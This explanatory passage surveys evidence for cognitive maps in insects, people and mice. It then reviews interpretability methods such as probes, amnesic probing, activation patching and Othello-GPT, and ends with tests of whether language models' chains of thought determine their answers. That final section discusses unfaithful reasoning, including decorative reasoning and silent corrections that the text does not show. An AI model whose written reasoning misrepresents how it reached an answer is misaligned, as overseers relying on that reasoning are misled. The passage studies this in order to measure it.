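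Patel and colleagues propose that bees could build a "vector map" by storing a home vector for each familiar place and combining these vectors to travel between places. However, both vectors in their experiment led home from the same feeder, and they acknowledge that they did not test whether bees store vectors for different places or combine them.

If the vector map worked as proposed, it would differ little from the classical cognitive map with which it is contrasted. The list "A = (300, 0), B = (0, 400)" is a set of coordinates with the nest as its origin. Whether it serves as a map depends on what the insect can do with it. Cruse and Wehner's insect can only compare an entry with its current position, so it sets a wrong course after someone carries it. An insect with a vector map could recognise the place where it had been released, retrieve that place's vector and set a new course. *Emergent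 spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* sets a higher standard. An animal with a map-like representation should be able to recover its coordinates from what it senses, and also to predict from its coordinates what it will sense.

The philosopher William Ramsey asked more generally, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), what an inner state must do to count as a representation. He argued that many of the states scientists call representations merely respond to one thing and cause another. The firing pin of a gun responds to the trigger and causes the shot, but saying that it represents the trigger adds nothing to the explanation. A map does count as a representation, because its parts are arranged like the parts of the terrain and its user relies on that likeness.

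Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski turned this into a causal test in *Structural representations: causally relevant and different from detectors* (2017). They used Woodward's notion of intervention. A map is working as a representation if its user's success depends on how closely it resembles the terrain, so that making it less accurate would make the user do worse. If someone could change only the insect's memory of B, from (0, 400) to (0, 300), the insect would stop 100 m short of B, so its memory passes the test. A map that someone could recite but never used would fail, as the experienced cook's recipe does.

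This test shows whether an animal relies on a likeness, but an animal with only a single vector can pass it, since the vector's length and direction correspond to something on the ground. To identify a map of many places, researchers also need to know which journeys a change in memory would affect. If the insect uses one entry for B on every journey, changing that entry will spoil its trips to B from the nest, from A and from anywhere else. If it has a separate vector for each pair of places, changing the one from the nest to B will leave the trip from A to B intact. Cruse and Wehner's insect has no map but would also miss B from both the nest and A, so a researcher would still have to carry it to another place to tell the difference.

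### A maze that no flat map can fit

People seem to have maps in their heads, and *Wormholes in virtual space* (Warren, Rothman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether they do by having them learn a place that no ordinary map could represent. People wore headsets and walked through an 11 m by 11 m virtual hedge maze containing eight objects, such as a cactus and a bookcase. Direct paths led from a home position to each object. In one version of the maze, two corridors each contained an invisible "wormhole". When someone walked through it, the program rotated the whole maze by 90° around them, so they kept walking straight ahead in the laboratory but were now in a corridor 6 or 10 m away in the maze. The views on either side of the wormhole matched, so nothing appeared to jump.

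Suppose she walks from home to the cactus and back, then from home to the bookcase, and from there through a wormhole to the cactus again. She has now found the cactus at two spots on the laboratory floor, 6 m apart. If she were building an accurate map from her own movements, this should cause her trouble.

Twenty people learned the wormhole maze and 19 learned an ordinary version. All practised walking from home to each object along paths without wormholes, which gave them enough information to locate every object correctly. About half of each group then walked from one object to another through the corridors. The rest walked to an object, then the maze vanished and they had to walk straight to where they thought another object was. The table shows results for pairs of objects near the wormholes.

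| Measure | Ordinary maze | Wormhole maze |
|---|---|---|
| Practice trips needed per object | 1.61 | 1.77 |
| Trips that used the wormhole route, or the same corridors in the ordinary maze | 28% | 84% |
| Average length of route | 12.3 m | 6.4 m |
| Average error of shortcuts, towards where the wormhole would put the object | 4° | 37° |
| Mismatch between shortcuts from A to B and from B to A | 9° | 75° |

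An accurate map would give 0° in the last two rows, while shortcuts based entirely on the wormhole routes would give 45° and 90°. People were therefore heading most of the way towards where the wormhole routes implied each object was. They learned the wormhole maze about as easily as the ordinary one, and none reported noticing anything strange. Individual shortcuts varied by around 30° in both mazes, so even people who learned the ordinary maze had only a rough idea of direction.

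Warren and colleagues conclude that people have a *labelled graph*, which is a network of places connected by paths. Each path is labelled with an approximate length, and each junction with the approximate angles between its paths. A person can estimate a shortcut by adding up the lengths and turns along a known route, without giving the places coordinates. The labels do not have to be consistent. For example, if the paths from home to A and from home to B are each 4 m long and meet at a right angle, A and B must be 5.7 m apart on a flat map, but a labelled graph can record a 2 m path between them. Warren and colleagues suggest that people miss the contradiction because recognising the cactus resets their path integration, so they never compare the two positions.

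Baumann and Mallot (2023), in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, replied that a distorted map would explain the same shortcuts. They started from a labelled graph of the wormhole maze, then had a computer move its points around on a flat surface until the distances and angles matched the labels as closely as possible. In the small example above, this adjustment might narrow the right angle to 60°, which would put A and B 4 m apart. The resulting map is distorted but still gives each place a single position.

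This map predicted people's shortcuts about as well as the graph did. For Warren's first experiment, the average error was 15° for the map and 12° for the graph. For a second experiment, with 11 people, it was 2° for the map and 6° for the graph. Neither difference was statistically significant. A distorted map may also be compatible with the 75° mismatch, which Warren and colleagues took as decisive evidence against maps. Baumann and Mallot measured each shortcut relative to the corridor where the person started. If people line up an inner map with the corridor around them, and the corridors are bent on that map, they will rotate the map differently at the cactus than at the bookcase.

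Baumann and Mallot go further and prefer the map, partly because it did much better on a statistic that penalises complexity. But most of that advantage arises because the statistic counts 162 numbers that specify the graph and only 82 that specify the map. Those numbers came from the layout of the maze and were not adjusted to fit people's behaviour, so it is doubtful that either theory should be penalised for them. The computation also produced two possible maps, and Baumann and Mallot used the one that fitted people's shortcuts better, although it agreed less well with the labels. The comparison shows that the wormhole data do not rule out a map, but it gives little reason to prefer one.

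In a graph, each label is independent, so correcting the length of one path leaves the others unchanged, whereas moving one place on a map changes its distance from every other place. Warren's results offer weak evidence that changes spread as they would on a map, because the wormholes also shifted people's shortcuts to objects that were not next to a wormhole. In the second experiment, shortcuts to the two neighbours of an affected object were off by 16° and 22°, though Warren and colleagues' statistical comparison assumed that a graph would give no error there. The evidence is weak because people might have estimated those shortcuts along routes through a wormhole too. A cleaner experiment would change the length of one corridor after people had learned the maze, let them walk only that corridor again, and test whether their shortcuts elsewhere changed.

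### Stimulating place cells

The best-known evidence for cognitive maps comes from place cells in the hippocampus, a region of the brain. These cells fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, and different cells respond to different parts. John O'Keefe, who discovered them in rats, and Lynn Nadel argued in *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map* (1978) that they form a map. But a cell could fire reliably in one corner of a room without affecting where the rat goes next.

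Nick Robinson and colleagues (2020) tested whether place cells affect behaviour in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*. Mice ran along a virtual corridor and learned to lick for a reward at one place. The researchers identified cells that fired near the reward, then used light to activate a few of them while the mouse was elsewhere in the corridor. The mice became more likely to lick there, as if they had reached the reward.

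This experiment changed the representation itself, and it shows that activity in place cells can influence what an animal does. That makes it stronger evidence than any recording could be. However, cells that fire near a reward might also carry information about the reward. If so, the light did more than change where the mouse took itself to be.

This result is much weaker evidence about the map's geometry. A mouse with a simple list of places, one of them marked "lick here", would respond in the same way, and so would a mouse with a labelled graph or a distorted map. To test the geometry, experimenters would have to alter how the places are related, for example by making the animal's brain treat two distant places as neighbours, and see whether the animal chose a different route. Recordings show that when experimenters change the shape of a room, the areas in which a rat's place cells fire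 stretch and shear but keep their connections. Supporters of graphs find this encouraging, but it is also consistent with a distorted map.

### Maps drawn on request

Anthropologists have had a similar dispute about people who travel long distances without paper maps. Alfred Gell argued in *How to Read a Map* (1985) that all navigators need a mental map, meaning beliefs about where places are that stay true wherever the navigator is. Navigators use these beliefs to work out what they should see from a given spot, then compare this with what they do see. Tim Ingold objected in *The Perception of the Environment* (2000) that travellers don't consult such a map. He argued that they know their way as a storyteller knows a story, by remembering how one view leads to the next, and that they find their way as they go.

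Kirill Istomin and Mark Dwyer compared the two theories in *Finding the Way* (2009), using fieldwork with reindeer herders in northeastern Europe and western Siberia. They argued that people can use both kinds of knowledge. This seems more plausible than either theory alone, since a herder might follow a familiar valley by its sequence of views but need something more like a map if a flood forces her to leave it.

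It is harder to find out which kind she is using at a given moment. If a visitor asks her for a map and she draws the rivers and camps in the right places, she knows a lot about where things are. But she may be putting the map together for the first time, from journeys she remembers separately, and may never have used it to find her way. And someone who draws badly may still have an excellent map in her head.

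In Warren's experiment, people who had learned the wormhole maze willingly drew maps of it without any crossed paths, although the maze can't be drawn correctly on a flat sheet without crossing some. They drew the wormhole routes shorter than the other group drew the same corridors, so they had not made the maps up. What they had learned in the maze probably shaped both their drawings and their walking, but that doesn't mean they navigated by anything like the drawing.

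McAvan and McNamara (2026), in *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, found a clearer difference between walking and drawing. They had 64 people explore two adjacent virtual rooms. For half of them, the rooms secretly overlapped by a metre, which made the space larger inside than outside. When the objects in the rooms became invisible, these people walked to within 34 cm of the right places on average, compared with 32 cm for those in ordinary rooms. Later, at a desk, they arranged pictures of the objects into a map and pointed from one imagined position to another. Their maps fitted ordinary, non-overlapping rooms better than the rooms they had explored. Their pointing was off by 45° on average, and by 82° when the overlap had reversed the true direction, while the others were off by 17° on average.

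McAvan and McNamara conclude that these people had formed an incorrect cognitive map rather than a graph. This is a reasonable interpretation of the drawing and pointing results, and people who drew better maps also pointed more accurately, which suggests that both tasks relied on the same representation. But it seems unlikely that anyone could have walked so accurately using that map alone. In the drawings, the four objects in each room formed nearly a square, with a width 0.95 times its depth, whereas the actual width was 1.31 times the depth. The walkers may have remembered where each object stood relative to the nearby walls and paintings, and worked out an overall layout only when asked for one.

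## Whether information found inside a neural network is used by it

Neural networks are much easier to experiment on than a mouse's place cells, because researchers can record every activation, set any of them to a new value and run the network again on the same input. The activations are unlabelled, so researchers first have to find out whether a piece of information is present, and then whether the output depends on it.

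### Reading activations with a probe

Researchers usually look for information in a network with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the information from the network's activations. For example, to find out whether a language model's activations distinguish nouns from verbs, they run the model on thousands of sentences whose words linguists have already labelled, and save the list of numbers that one layer computes for each word. Then they train the probe to predict the labels from these lists, without changing the model, and test the probe on new sentences.

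The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. With only two activations, 0.8 and −0.3, it might compute:

noun score = 2 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.3) = 1.3

verb score = −1 × 0.8 + 2 × (−0.3) = −1.4

The probe answers "noun" because the noun score is higher. Training adjusts the probe's weights until its answers match the labels in the training data as often as possible. A nonlinear probe has extra layers, so it can do more computation than a linear one.

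High accuracy means that the probe, a classifier, can work out the labels from the model's activations. But the model never receives the probe's answer, and its later layers may not work out the labels themselves. Activations also usually preserve which word the model is reading, so a probe that has memorised that "cat" is a noun can be right even if the model does not represent nouns.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can memorise by giving each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. "Cat" might get tag 17 wherever it appears. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words, so Hewitt and Liang subtracted its accuracy on random tags from its accuracy on real parts of speech and called the difference *selectivity*. On activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real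 tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo.

The control can also change what researchers conclude about a model. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 points. The higher accuracy on the first layer may only mean that the word's identity is easier to read there.

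*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that probes need controls, but not one that gives each word a fixed random tag. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, while its random tag never changes, so the control is an artificial task that rewards pure memorisation. This is a reasonable objection to treating the control as equivalent to part-of-speech tagging, but the control still measures memorisation, and researchers continue to adapt it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among internal states at the same position in a model's reasoning, because a probe could otherwise score well by reading the position. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat this control.

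The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a network's activations encode a property, but the network may not use that property.

### Information that a network does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help with the task. Probes still classified new sentences as past or present tense from these networks' activations with 78–83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Their accuracy was almost the same for networks trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

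Much of this information predated training, because the networks started from word representations that other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random representations instead, accuracy fell to 61–63%, but this was still above chance and about the same whether or not tense was useful for the task. They also trained networks to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task.

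If a network uses a piece of information, removing it should make the network worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried this on BERT, another language model from 2018. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and deleted the part of the activations that the probe relied on. If u is a direction in the space of activations, with length 1, deleting it from a list of activations h means computing

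h′ = h − (h · u)u

so that every list has the same value, zero, along u. They then trained a new probe on what remained, deleted its directions too, and continued until no linear probe could do better than naming the commonest label. BERT's final layer then had to predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, because this test included them in its input. The table shows the results for five of the six properties.

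| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deleting the property | Word accuracy after deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
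| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Part of speech clearly mattered, since deleting it did far more damage than deleting random directions. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical role mattered too, but the evidence for that is much weaker. Removing grammatical role meant deleting 738 directions, and BERT's lists have only 768 numbers, so almost nothing is left whichever directions are deleted.

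Information about where phrases start was easy to read from BERT's activations, but deleting it did no harm, so BERT seems not to have used it at that point in the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it in an earlier layer. Some of it may also have survived the deletion in a form that linear probes can't read. Across the six properties, how well a probe could read a property did not predict how much BERT relied on it, though six is a small sample for finding a correlation.

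### Swapping one activation for another

Deleting information is a rather blunt intervention. In activation patching, researchers replace an activation with one that the same network computed for a different input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researchers save its activations.
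2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and they record its output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but they overwrite one component's activations with those saved from the clean run. The rest of the network then computes as usual.

If the model now answers "Paris", the replaced activations matter for choosing between the two cities. To measure how much, researchers compare logits, the scores that a model computes for each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. The logit difference here is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". The normalised effect of the patch is

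(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, which makes "Paris" about 55 times as probable as "Rome". In the corrupted run it is −2.0, so "Rome" is about 7 times as probable as "Paris". In the patched run it is 2.5, and "Paris" is ahead again, by a factor of about 12. The effect is then

(2.5 − (−2.0)) / (4.0 − (−2.0)) = 4.5 / 6.0 = 0.75

The patch has restored three quarters of the difference between the runs. This does not make the component responsible for three quarters of the answer, because another component on the same route to the output might score 0.6 by itself. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit differences over probabilities, which can hide components that push against the right answer. If "Paris" already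 has a probability near zero, a component that lowers its logit further hardly changes the probability.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, putting corrupted activations into a clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the two directions test different things. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on that component.

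In a hypothetical network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", one component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds when it receives both words. If the corrupted input is two random words, restoring the copying component doesn't recover the completion, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Corrupting that component in a clean run, however, breaks the completion. If either of two components can do a job alone, restoring one is enough, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still works.

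### A board that can be edited

Othello is a game for two players who place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A player must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of her own, and all the trapped discs change to her colour. The set of legal moves therefore changes throughout the game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of moves such as "E3", and it never received the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network. Memorisation alone does not explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers removed all training games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

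Researchers trained probes to read from Othello-GPT's activations whether each square of the board was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about more than 20% of squares, but nonlinear probes were wrong about as few as 1.7%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe itself computed the board from the moves. A nonlinear probe was wrong about roughly 26% of squares when reading an untrained network, which suggests that much of the probe's accuracy depended on what Othello-GPT learned in training. But this doesn't show that Othello-GPT used this information about the board to choose its moves.

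To test that, Li and colleagues adjusted the model's activations over several layers until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They then compared the legal moves on this edited board with the same number of the model's most probable moves, counting every legal move the model missed and every illegal one it included. The average was 0.12 errors, whereas the model's original predictions averaged 2.68 when judged against the edited board. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce (0.06 errors against 2.59), so the model can't have been relying on similar positions from its training.

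Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Suppose an activation is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then gives 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so no fixed weight can turn this activation into a colour. Linear probes trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc's owner just by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

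They also found that, from about the middle of a game onwards, the model often finds the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe can first read the whole board correctly. Near the end of a game, few squares are empty and many of those are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the model's representation of the board late in the game still changed the moves as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors. The model may well have more than one way of finding legal moves.

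In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report recovering the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than earlier work provided. It is strong evidence that many kinds of network learn the layout, but higher accuracy does not show whether they use it.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, studied how the model gets from the board to a move. They could describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one late layer fairly well with short rules about the board, such as one for when discs along a particular diagonal make a square legal. They then set the neurons for one such pattern to zero. Outside the centre of the board, this lowered the square's logit by an average of 1.85 when that pattern made the square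 legal, but by only 0.68 when a different pattern did. The square's probability fell below 1% of its original value in only 7.7% of the relevant positions, so Singh and colleagues think their account misses other mechanisms.

### A street map that does not fit together

A model can predict well without a representation as orderly as Othello-GPT's board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models' directions were nearly always valid.

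If two routes bring a taxi to the same junction, the same turns should be possible afterwards. A model that tracks its position on a coherent map will therefore treat the two routes alike. The taxi models often did not, and their directions implied an incoherent street map. Their performance broke down when the researchers forced detours. Forcing a detour resembles the test of carrying a bee away from a feeder, since both put the traveller somewhere its usual routine would not have taken it.

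The two cases are compatible because they test different claims. The Othello edits test whether changing one square changes the next move in the right way. The taxi tests examine whether all of a model's directions could come from a single map. A probe might read a taxi's position correctly at every junction, and the model might even use that position to choose its next turn, while the streets implied by its directions elsewhere still don't fit on one map.

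### How interventions mislead

A cook who has been reading a recipe card might make the same soup from memory if someone hid the card. Networks can have similar backups, so disabling a component can lead a researcher to underestimate what it does in an ordinary run. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2, a small language model, uses certain components to copy the name "Mary" into its answer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe how, when researchers disable one of these, another that is normally inactive takes over. They cite an estimate that the backup makes up for about 70% of the lost effect. If a component normally adds 1.0 to the logit for "Mary", disabling it would then lower the logit by only 0.3.

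An intervention can also make something falsely appear to be a cause by setting activations to values the network never produces itself. If an activation normally stays between 9 and 11, setting it to zero removes information but also gives later layers a value outside the range they received in training. *reward-lens* (2026) warns of this problem with setting activations to zero. Substituting the activation's average value, or its value on a similar input, is usually safer.

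Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of producing the corrupted run in a test of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. One added random noise to the representation of a fact's subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the other replaced the subject with a similar one. With noise, the effect of patching peaked around layer 16, which suggested that recall was concentrated there. With replacement, that peak was only a fifth to a half as high. In the task with John and Mary, noise also made one component seem to harm the model's answers, although earlier work had found that this component helps by detecting the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal workings, but they call their evidence tentative.

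Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching can activate a normally dormant pathway. This can happen in an invented network with three activations, a, b and c, whose output is b + c. Both a and c encode the landmark, but a does not affect the output. Because b is always 0, c alone determines the answer, though changing b would change the output.

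| Run | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Corrupted, with direction a + b patched | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Patching a alone has no effect because no later computation uses it, and patching b alone has no effect because b is 0 in both runs. But researchers often patch a direction that mixes several activations. Along the direction that combines a and b equally, their sum is 1 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. To raise the sum from −1 to 1, the patch adds 1 to each activation. This gives b a value it never normally has and changes the output from −1 to 0, a normalised effect of 0.5. The direction seems to carry half of the effect, although neither a nor b influences the answer in an ordinary run.

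Interventions need controls as much as probes do. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on a hint that had influenced the answer. In the most promising case, a direction in the activations predicted the hint almost perfectly, and editing that direction had a larger effect than editing a comparable random one. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels, which contained no information about the hint, reproduced 61–76% of the effect, so a random direction alone would have been too weak a control.

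### What a claim of use has to specify

The claim that a model uses a representation is too vague to test until someone specifies what value would replace the representation's current one, which behaviour would then change, and on which inputs.

A change inside a network may affect one output but not another, so it matters which behaviour is measured. Eftekharizadeh points out that an edit can slightly shift the probabilities of the next word without changing any of the text the model writes. Someone who reads only the text would miss this effect, which measuring the probabilities would reveal.

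The effect of deleting information from a network can depend on the input. Deleting information about phrase boundaries from BERT did no harm when BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's original training, deleting information about the ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for deleting random directions. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, found a similar dependence in models that reason through a series of internal states instead of written text. Setting one of these states to zero changed 10–20% or more of the answers to arithmetic problems in several models, but mostly less than 10% of the answers to common-sense questions.

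The replacement value determines what a patch tests. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which components deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the original sentence shows which ones deal with the language. The same component could therefore affect the output in only one of the two experiments.

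A properly specified claim about Othello-GPT would be that, in positions from random games, changing a disc's owner in the activations changes which moves the model predicts as legal. The experiments support this well. They don't show that the model's internal representation of the board is its only way of finding legal moves, or that a model trained to win would use such a representation in the same way. A claim that a network does not use some information needs the same details and is harder to establish, because an edit that has no effect may have missed the layer where the information matters, or a backup mechanism may have compensated for the edit.

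## Whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer

Unlike an explanation given afterwards, a chain of thought can change a model's answer, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. The text can therefore hold part of the calculation, like a figure that someone jots down while doing arithmetic.

### Two routes from question to answer

Suppose a print shop has 4 boxes of 12 pamphlets and 7 loose ones, and a model must give the total. The model may write 48, then use the written 48 to get 55, so the question affects the answer through the text. It may instead get 55 directly from the question and write the steps alongside, so the question affects the answer without going through the text.

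The second route goes through the model's activations, which the written reasoning may not reflect. The model computes these at each token from the question and the text so far, and later tokens draw on them. A model could carry the number 55 forward in this way while writing about something else. Both routes can also operate at once, a pattern Bao and colleagues called full connection.

To tell the routes apart, researchers keep the question fixed and change the text. This is easier than most interventions on people. As Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from a Canadian research institute, explains, a model restarted on an edited chain of thought cannot distinguish it from its own. With Q for the question, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer:

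P(A | Q, do(C)) = P(A | Q, C)

This equation fails for the barometer, but it holds here because a model's answer depends only on the question, the text and the random choice of tokens, not on who wrote the text. However, an experimenter may give the model a text it would almost never write, and its response may reveal little about an ordinary run.

### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model questions from eight multiple-choice question sets and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, most of them three to six sentences long.

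In the first experiment, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. In the second, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. The original model had correctly multiplied the two and chosen 7.2%. When the other model changed the 24% in the reasoning to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

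The table gives results for five of the eight tests. The last two columns show roughly how often changing the text changed the answer, averaged over the places where the change could occur, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

| Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
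| LogiQA (logic problems) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Reasoning raised accuracy on LogiQA by only one point, yet changing the reasoning often changed the answer. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered accuracy. Because reasoning can affect an answer without improving it, the gain in accuracy is a poor measure of how much the answer depends on the reasoning.

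If the answer stays the same after part of the reasoning is cut, the model did not need that part. It might still have used the text if it had been there, because it may have worked out from the question something it would otherwise have copied. Inserting a mistake tests whether the model uses the text when it is present. Mistakes had a larger effect than cuts on all eight tests, as one would expect if models sometimes use text they do not need. But the model also wrote a new ending after each mistake, and random variation in those endings may explain some of the difference.

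Lanham and colleagues then tested whether the punctuation or word choice of the reasoning carried hidden information. A model that had not seen the question paraphrased the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model continued from the paraphrase. Accuracy hardly changed, which is evidence against hidden information. It doesn't show that the meaning of the reasoning affected the answer, because paraphrasing would also make no difference if the reasoning had no effect at all.

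Finally, they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to see whether the model just needed more tokens to compute with. Accuracy did not improve, and on some tests it fell slightly. Extra computation alone was therefore not enough for this model, though a model trained to use the dots might do better. In a later version of this test, Zaman and Srivastava replace the whole chain of thought with a single "...", because repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. If the answer changes, something in the text mattered, but the test can't identify what.

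### Removing one sentence

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 newer models by deleting one sentence of the reasoning at a time and measuring how often the answer changed (*necessity*). They also gave the model each sentence alone and measured how often it was enough to recover the answer (*sufficiency*). On school maths problems, necessity was 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.8% for GPT-5.4. It was 87.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini and over 90% for two versions of DeepSeek-R1, which developers had trained by rewarding successful reasoning. They conclude that this training explains the difference, and that most other models' reasoning is decorative.

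If deleting single sentences from a model's reasoning rarely changes its answer, that is weak evidence that the reasoning has no effect on the answer, because sentences often repeat information. If one sentence says that there are 48 pamphlets in boxes and the next begins "Adding 7 to the 48", deleting either one still leaves the number in the other. The model could do without any one sentence and still fail if all of them were deleted.

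Some of the high figures are doubtful too. On film reviews, where the only answers are "positive" and "negative", a single sentence recovered o4-mini's answer 1.6% of the time. Guessing would recover it about half the time, so many of the trials probably produced no usable answer rather than the opposite one. Another model, Kimi-K2.5, scored between 0% and 3% on the same reviews when it had to answer without reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty tried three ways of asking and concluded that it cannot answer without writing out its steps, but a model that could only guess would still score about 50%. The results for DeepSeek-R1 on maths don't have this problem, because guessing almost never gives the right number.

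### If the answer follows an altered number 70 times in 100

Suppose an experimenter collects 100 correct solutions to problems like the one about pamphlets. In each, she alters an intermediate result, such as changing 48 to 58, and lets the model finish. In 70 of them, the final answer follows the altered number, so the model says 65 instead of 55. In those solutions the answer depended on what the text said. The other 30 might divide up like this:

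| What the model does after the altered number | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Points out the mistake, recalculates and gives the original answer | 12 |
| Carries on without comment and gives the original answer | 11 |
| Gives an answer that matches neither number | 4 |
| Gives the original answer because the solution never uses the altered number | 3 |

When the model points out the mistake, it has read the 58, compared it with the question and written a new 48, which it can then use, so it would be wrong to conclude that it bypassed its text 30 times. In an ordinary run it might simply have read the first 48. The four odd answers don't follow from the altered number. The change may still have caused them, or they may be ordinary slips, so the experimenter should rerun the solutions without altering them and count how many answers change anyway. In the last three solutions, the experimenter tested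 the wrong number.

The 11 silent corrections remain to be explained. The model may have recalculated 4 × 12 without writing it down, or it may have arrived at 55 before it reached the altered line. It may have seen the problem in training. It may also have copied a 48 that the experimenter left unchanged elsewhere in the text, in which case its answer still depended on the text.

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) altered numbers in word problems that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B had solved correctly, and read the solutions themselves to separate open from silent corrections. All three models recovered more often when the number was 101 too high than when it was 1 too high. The larger error led to more open corrections and fewer silent ones in GPT-4, but to many more silent ones in the other two models.

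Yee and colleagues also varied how much evidence of the right number remained. GPT-4 recovered most often when the altered number had already appeared correctly, and least often when they had altered a result everywhere it occurred. Its open corrections followed this pattern closely, but its silent ones varied less. They infer that different mechanisms produce the two kinds of correction. This is plausible, although different responses to a few changes in the text do not establish what the mechanisms are.

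They call silent corrections unfaithful because the text contains 58 and the answer depends on 48. But the experimenter inserted the 58, and the model's own text may have been accurate before that change. Better evidence would be a model that makes a mistake by itself and then corrects it without comment. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such cases and found them only where the model had probably seen the question during training.

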